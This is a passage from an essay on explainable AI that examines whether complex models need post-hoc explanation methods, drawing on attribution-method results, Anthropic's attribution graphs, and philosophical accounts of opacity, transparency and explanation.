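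The theorem covers every model in a rich class, including strange ones nobody would build. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that these methods can fail on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. These results suggest that the failures are not limited to strange models. There are exceptions, such as linear models, for which the paper notes that most attribution methods are reliable.

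They also find that the plain gradient is often more reliable than SHAP for questions about very small changes. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result that gradients can be uninformative, because a gradient correctly describes an infinitesimal change but implies nothing about a change of any particular size without a bound on the curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can enter several higher incomes and look at the results. This is a post-hoc explanation method in the broad sense, and it works on a model of any complexity. But it requires a precise question, and a developer who doesn't yet suspect that her classifier relies on snow won't think of removing the snow. She may still be able to use LIME to find possible problems,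 which she can then test.

### Saying where an explanation holds

Günther and colleagues found that some explanations become informative when they come with a guarantee about a region around the case. For instance, if the model's slope is limited, a gradient is informative when the lender also states how little the gradient varies among similar applicants. The later paper *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea.

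In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of \$50,000 and an account balance of \$4,000, and advises her to raise the balance to \$14,000. She might plan to earn an extra \$5,000 a year and save it, reaching the target at 34. But the advice was for someone aged 32 with an income of \$50,000. She is assuming that a balance of \$14,000 will still be enough when her age and income have changed, and that a higher balance would be as good as exactly \$14,000. In a random forest, either assumption may be false. The counterfactual is correct, but she has no way to check these assumptions.

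An explanation card states such limits in ordinary language. In another example, which uses old German credit data, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It says that the advice holds for any larger amount and regardless of her housing, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a change of job might alter the result. It also describes the other applicants who would get the same advice.

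This is much more useful to the applicant than the counterfactual alone, and it makes the bank responsible for saying what she can infer. The model in that example is a single decision tree, so the limits of the advice are fairly easy to find, because every leaf covers a definite block of applicants. For an ensemble or a deep network, the region in which the advice holds could be very small or hard to compute. The bank could then state on the card that the advice is fragile, but the applicant would still not know how to get the loan.

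### Looking inside the network

All these theorems are about particular methods of explaining single predictions. They don't cover other ways developers can study a trained model, such as comparing its behaviour across thousands of cases, testing it on inputs they design, or examining its internal calculations.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of those internal calculations. Researchers have full access to the network and try to find out what its parts do, so their problem is the one in premise 1.

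In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a method called *attribution graphs* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. A single unit in a language model's network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the calculation in each layer. This network has millions of artificial units, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers call these units *features*, but they are not inputs like income or age. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

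To study one prompt, the researchers replace those parts of the model with the features. The features imitate the parts imperfectly, so the researchers add a correction at each point so that the result matches the original model's calculation for that prompt. They also hold fixed which earlier words the model draws on at each step. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, so the researchers can calculate it. The attribution graph shows the features, the corrections and the strongest links between them, from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

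The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to reach "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Correctly predicting how a change would affect the original model is better evidence than a plausible graph alone.

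The method covers only part of what the model does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, tested the replacement without corrections on a smaller model, and even the largest version gave the same most likely next word or word fragment as the original only about half the time. The corrections close this gap numerically, but they stand for calculations that nobody has explained. The graphs also don't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on, because the researchers hold that choice fixed.

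Rudin's fidelity argument applies here too, since the features belong to a second network that differs from the original model. But the researchers can measure how much of a result passes through the corrections and check a proposed mechanism by changing the original model. Fleisher's comparison with science fits this work better than it fits a list of weights sent to an applicant, because the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it.

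Later work at Anthropic suggests that some of the remaining complexity comes from the way researchers describe the network. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. Separate features responded to different numbers of characters since the last line break, but they all lay along one curve, which the model used to represent the count. Describing the curve was simpler than listing the features and the links between them. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one narrow skill, and people had to find the simpler description themselves.

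### When no method works

So premise 4 is false of the standard tools for many questions about many models. A lender that sends SHAP values to a refused applicant may not give her anything she can use to get the loan. Some critics conclude from results like these that the demand for explanations was misguided.

A loan applicant still needs an explanation if SHAP can't provide one, because her reasons for wanting to understand the decision existed before anyone chose a method. Similarly, a patient whose drug doesn't work still needs treatment, though she can no longer say she needs that drug. The lender may still be able to answer the applicant's question by running the model again with a higher income. If no method can answer it, the lender has to choose between using a model that people can understand and leaving her without an answer.

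## Whether the claim is empirical or conceptual

How each of the four premises could be refuted depends on what kind of claim it makes. People have attacked and defended the premises with proofs, experiments, court rulings and moral arguments, but each of these can settle only some kinds of question. An experiment, for example, can't show that a lender owes an applicant reasons.

### Three ways to read the claim

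Premise 1 is that nobody can understand a sufficiently complex model by inspecting it. If "sufficiently complex" means "too complex for anyone to understand", the premise is true by definition, but we can't use it to learn whether a particular model is incomprehensible. To apply it to the lender's ensemble of 500 trees, we would first have to find out whether people can understand the ensemble, and then we would no longer need the premise. Rudin similarly defines a black box partly as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend. This is a problem only if someone uses the definition as evidence that a particular network is incomprehensible.

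Premise 1 is empirical only if complexity is measured without reference to people, for example by the number of parameters. It is then a claim about human abilities, aids and time, and it could be false. It is false if it covers every model with more than a billion parameters. The last layer of such a model could multiply everything it receives by zero and add 1. The model would then output 1 for every input, and anyone who read the last layer could see this. Training would hardly ever produce such a model, so premise 1 may still hold for the models that training typically produces, but that generalisation needs evidence.

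How someone responds to a counterexample can show whether they mean the claim as empirical or conceptual. Suppose engineers learned to read the parameters of a large language model as easily as they read code. Someone who replied that the model can't have been complex would be relying on a definition of complexity, while someone who admitted to having underestimated the engineers would have been making an empirical claim.

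These readings are easy to confuse because writers use "opacity" in two ways. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. If opacity were a property of the model, like its number of layers, measuring the model's complexity might seem enough to determine how opaque it is.

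The claim that someone *ought* to get an explanation is normative. This is easy to miss because "need" can mean either that something is required for a purpose or that someone is entitled to it. A developer's colleagues can check whether she needs an explanation method to find a fault in her classifier, but no test of the model can show whether a lender owes an applicant an explanation.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) suggest that the legal right to an explanation is really about justification, because people want to know what justifies a decision about them. They add that giving those reasons requires some explanation of the decision, but not a full account of how the model works. So even if everyone agreed that the lender owes the applicant its reasons, whether the reasons it gives are the ones that affected her score would still be an empirical question.

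### Humphreys on essential opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys made an influential attempt to define opacity in terms of human limits. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems, if any. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time *t* if X doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. If $R$ is the set of these elements and $K_X(t)$ is everything X knows at *t*, the process is opaque when

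$$R \not\subseteq K_X(t)$$

The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of $R$. This can hold even if X can learn about any single element of $R$ she chooses.

Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque. Beisbart and Räz apply his idea to deep networks because people can't follow the calculations in training or prediction within a reasonable time. If they are right, human nature might connect complexity to opacity, as premise 1 requires. Whether it does depends on what "impossible, given the nature of X" and "all of the epistemically relevant elements" mean.

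### What human nature rules out

One person can work through the lender's ensemble by hand in an afternoon and write down every result, so human nature doesn't prevent anyone from knowing its steps. A language model with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word or word fragment. One person would need almost 160 years to do these by hand at five seconds each.

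A team of 10,000 people who shared the multiplications and worked eight hours a day would finish in under three weeks. Humphreys writes that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand the calculations in most simulations, but this team could reproduce the calculation for one word. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same team would need almost 50 years. What a team can do therefore depends on its size and the size of the model, as well as on human nature.

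No member of the team would know all the steps. Humphreys compares this with sciences in which researchers divide the work and no one person understands all of it, though he thinks the opacity of computation has very different sources. Even with a record of a billion multiplications, the team would still not know why the model chose that word.

Whether software can remove the opacity depends on whether X is a person alone or a person with a computer. Mathematicians faced a similar question when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) describes the dispute that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians can't survey this proof, because nobody could check it by hand. Paul Teller replied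 that Appel and Haken did survey the configurations, with the help of a computer. An engineer who runs a network and records every intermediate value has surveyed its calculation by Teller's standard but not by Tymoczko's. The two could agree on everything she did and still disagree about whether she surveyed the calculation, so this part of the dispute is conceptual.

Humphreys himself allows that opacity can disappear without any change in human nature. Frigg and Reiss had imagined that mathematicians might find new functions that solve a simulation's equations directly. Humphreys agreed that the opacity would then disappear. The population formula $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$ is a small example. Its results after ten rounds were very different for starts of 0.51 and 0.52, for no obvious reason, but it has a direct solution:

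$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n \theta), \quad \text{where } \theta = \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}$$

Each round doubles an angle, so ten rounds multiply it by 1,024. The angles for 0.51 and 0.52 differ by about 0.01 radians at the start and by more than 10 at the end. The function $\sin^2$ repeats every 3.14 radians, so the two angles end up more than three cycles apart, which is why such similar starting values can give such different results. Someone could work through all ten rounds by hand, and so know every step, without noticing why the results differ.

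### Which elements matter

Beisbart objects that Humphreys doesn't make clear what the "epistemically relevant elements" are, since one can divide a calculation into steps in many ways. Large steps are probably relevant, but there are few enough for a person to know them. The ensemble, for example, has two large steps: each tree produces a number, and the model adds up the numbers. Small steps may be too numerous to know, but probably not all of them are relevant, since an applicant's question will rarely depend on one particular test out of 3,000. Either way, the ensemble might not count as opaque under Humphreys' definition, even though its users can't tell why it refused someone.

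Humphreys says that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Beisbart replies that it depends on the aims of the investigation. He also rejects tying relevance to each person's own projects, because a process would then never be opaque to someone who didn't care about its elements. This problem goes away if relevance depends on what a purpose requires. A doctor may not care how the pneumonia model treats asthma, but she needs to know how it does to decide safely which patients to send home.

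People can understand a process without knowing all its elements. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) gives the example of the equations for fluid flow, which work well although they ignore the fluid's particles. Knowing all the elements isn't enough for understanding either. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence.

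If understanding neither requires nor follows from knowing all the elements, essential opacity doesn't imply that nobody can understand a model or that explanation methods are needed. A post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many processes in our brains are inaccessible to us. Yet people usually manage without a special method for explaining those processes.

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also argues, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. This view fits the lender's models better, because the ensemble can be more opaque than the scorecard without being impossible to understand. It also makes premise 1 easier to test, since researchers can measure difficulty. But evidence that people find a model difficult to understand supports a weaker claim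 than "nobody can understand it".

### Three kinds of transparency

How opaque a model is also depends on what someone wants to know about it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) notes that scientists depend on complex systems that often can't be made fully transparent. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency and argues that a system can have any one of them without the others.

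*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Someone can have the first without the second. For example, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages. They knew what the packages were supposed to calculate, but they discovered errors in the code only by comparing the results.

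*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

Applied to two published models, the distinction gives these results:

| Kind of transparency | Lender's scorecard | Open-weight language model |
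|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Anyone who can multiply and add can learn the rule by reading it. | Researchers know the rules for only a few narrow tasks. |
| **Structural** | A programmer can check how the software calculates the score. | Engineers can trace every calculation but often can't say what it contributes. |
| **Run** | The scorecard alone can't reveal that a clerk mistyped an applicant's missed payments. | Someone who runs the model herself can record the input and every intermediate value. |

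The scorecard is easier to understand than the language model in the first two rows. In the last row, an applicant may know less about what happened in her case than an engineer knows about one run of the language model, even though the scorecard is far simpler. Whether the more complex model is more opaque therefore depends on what someone wants to know.

Creel uses this distinction to criticise Humphreys. She argues that speed isn't the real obstacle, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards. She also denies that tracing every step would reveal the algorithm. An engineer could follow an image through every unit of a network without finding out why the network classified it correctly.

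She thinks that LIME offers some functional transparency, because it shows which features mattered most to one decision. It offers no structural transparency, because the linear model it reports is not part of the original model. A different method helped with run transparency. Google researchers generated pictures of the features a network used to recognise dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They learned something about the training data from the pictures, but not which units they would have to change.

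### Explainable but hard to understand

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish explanation from understanding in *What is Interpretability?*. Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable, though it may make the explanation harder to understand. They defend this for four philosophical accounts of explanation, including Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 *deductive-nomological* account.

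On that account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument in which at least one law or law-like statement is an essential premise. For example, if a steel ball on a table starts to roll towards a magnet, its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought the magnet close.

Now replace the law with several more detailed laws about magnetic force and motion that together imply it. If $L$ is the original law, $E$ the facts, $x$ the event and $\vdash$ means "implies", then

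$$\text{if } L, E \vdash x \ \text{ and } \ L_1, \dots, L_n \vdash L, \ \text{ then } \ L_1, \dots, L_n, E \vdash x$$

The new argument is longer, but it is still a deduction from laws and facts, so it is still an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with experts 90% of the time. An explanation of one result would list the network's structure, all its weights, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The result follows deductively from these. The same kind of explanation works for a refusal by the lender's ensemble, using its 500 trees and the applicant's details.

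The lender could change either this model or the scorecard tomorrow. If that means their rules aren't laws, then neither model has a deductive-nomological explanation, and complexity isn't the reason.

According to Erasmus and colleagues, understanding differs from explanation because it also requires a person who can grasp the explanation. An engineer might understand an explanation that a radiologist can't. Erasmus and colleagues define *interpretation* as turning an explanation into a more understandable one, and classify LIME and SHAP as interpretation methods.

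Beisbart and Räz find this distinction "rather stipulative". They point out that researchers who try to make networks interpretable usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to interpret. This fairly describes how researchers use the words, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which concerns what counts as an explanation under existing philosophical accounts.

### Prasetya's objection

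Yunus Prasetya argued that Erasmus and colleagues had overlooked the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* account. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's theory, for example, uses the same laws for planets, tides and falling stones. Prasetya argued that complexity can make a phenomenon less explainable on this account. An argument that describes the ensemble's 32,000 leaves is much more complex, yet it might explain only that one lender's decisions.

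Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede in *Interpretability and Unification* that such a description can reduce unification. But they argue that the resulting derivation still belongs to some set of arguments that unifies scientific beliefs, even if another set unifies them better. They consider it a less impressive explanation, but still an explanation. They also argue that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has its own recurring patterns. For instance, researchers use gradient descent to analyse many networks, and a single network design can serve many tasks.

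Their first reply works only if derivations from less unified sets count as explanations. Kitcher's account is usually read as counting only those from the set that unifies best, and on that reading Prasetya's objection stands. The point about recurring patterns doesn't remove the objection. Gradient descent helps explain how many networks got their weights, but deriving one refusal from one network still requires that network's particular weights.

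### What remains of the claim

Even if the indefeasibility thesis is true, it leaves most of the original argument intact. The thesis refutes the claim that complex models have no explanation at all, at least on the deductive-nomological account. But Lundberg and Lee's argument starts from the observation that complex models aren't easy to *understand*, and Erasmus and colleagues agree. In Erasmus and colleagues' terms, the conclusion would be that people need methods for making existing explanations understandable.

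The applicant has the same problem whichever name we give it. A list of every test in the ensemble would explain the refusal of her application in the deductive sense, but she couldn't use it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this kind of answer when it held that a complex formula isn't intelligible enough for a customer. Still, the thesis does help to separate the logical question of whether a list of rules and facts implies a decision from the empirical question of whether a person can understand the list.

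### Explanatory optimism

The thesis doesn't guarantee that a complex network has any explanation that people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a conjecture about this, the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, including neural networks that have learned general patterns. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the conjecture is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

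The conjecture is compatible with premise 1, because people may be unable to understand a network by inspecting it but still able to understand it with the right explanation. If both claims are true, explanation methods might provide understanding that inspection can't. If even the weak form of the conjecture is false, premise 4 fails for every method whenever the purpose requires understanding most of what the network does, though a method might still serve a more limited purpose.

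The danger to the conjecture comes from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*. If $C_M$ is the set of concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the set that people have, the alien concepts $C_A$ are a subset of $C_M \setminus C_H$, the machine's concepts that people lack. A concept is alien only if nobody can effectively translate it into terms that people understand, so concepts that people could learn with effort don't count.

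Researchers could support the conjecture by finding unfamiliar concepts in networks and teaching them to people. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showing four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then got better at solving such positions. This is encouraging, but four experts in one game are a small sample, and a player can find the program's move without understanding why it is good. Anthropic's discovery that a language model counts characters along a curve also supports the conjecture, because it replaced many separate features with one simple description.

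Evidence against the conjecture would be a concept that clearly affects a network's behaviour but that skilled people fail to grasp after years of work with good tools. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, since someone might succeed later. A proof that every explanation of the concept is too long for one person to read would be stronger. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, so the proof would have to rule out explanations shorter than that. But Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a consistent mathematical theory can't prove, for any particular object, that its shortest description exceeds a certain length. For standard mathematics, this limit is far below two billion words. Such proofs are therefore more promising for restricted forms of explanation, like the proof that a tree needs at least 199 leaves to compare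 two numbers up to 100.

Sarkar is pessimistic because people can absorb only so much information from an explanation, so explanations have to leave out more detail as models grow. An explanation with 100 numbers has one for every 10 million parameters in a billion-parameter model, but only one for every 10 billion in a trillion-parameter model. However, the lost detail matters only if it affects what someone wants to know. Some large models also have a short description that leaves out nothing, like the linear model whose weights all equal 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect networks to contain patterns that allow shorter descriptions, because the world has such patterns and networks learn general rules from it. How far this holds for large networks is an empirical question.

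The conjecture could also become true by definition. The strong form applies only to systems "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If researchers put every system they couldn't understand outside the class, nothing could refute the conjecture. Premise 1 had the same problem with "sufficiently complex". Both terms need definitions that don't depend on what people can understand.

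### What could refute each premise

Most of the premises combine more than one kind of claim. For premise 2, Sarkar cites studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from media recommendation systems or search suggestions. These studies are evidence of what people want in everyday use, but not of whether anyone has a right to an explanation. For premise 3, a test can show how accurate a simpler model is, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy is enough. For premise 4, a proof can show what follows from an explanation, but we can only find out what people learn from it by doing research with them.

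| Premise | Kind of claim | Finding that would refute the empirical part |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Nobody can understand a sufficiently complex model by inspecting it, even with full access.** | Empirical if complexity has an independent measure. Definitional if "sufficiently complex" means "too complex to understand". | Readers with full access but no separate explanation method can reliably answer the relevant questions about typical trained models above the stated level of complexity. |
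| **2. Someone has a purpose that requires understanding the model.** | Empirical if understanding is a means to a goal. Normative if the purpose is to give people reasons they have a right to. | People achieve the goal just as well by testing the model or checking its record, without understanding how it works. |
| **3. No model that people can understand by inspection would do the job well enough.** | Mostly empirical, with a normative choice about what is "well enough". Mathematical where a proof rules out every small model of a given kind. | A model that its users can understand by inspection meets the chosen standard on new cases. |
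| **4. A post-hoc explanation method supplies the understanding that the purpose requires.** | Mathematical where it concerns what an explanation implies about the model. Empirical where it concerns what people learn from it. | People who get the explanation answer the relevant questions no better than people who don't. |
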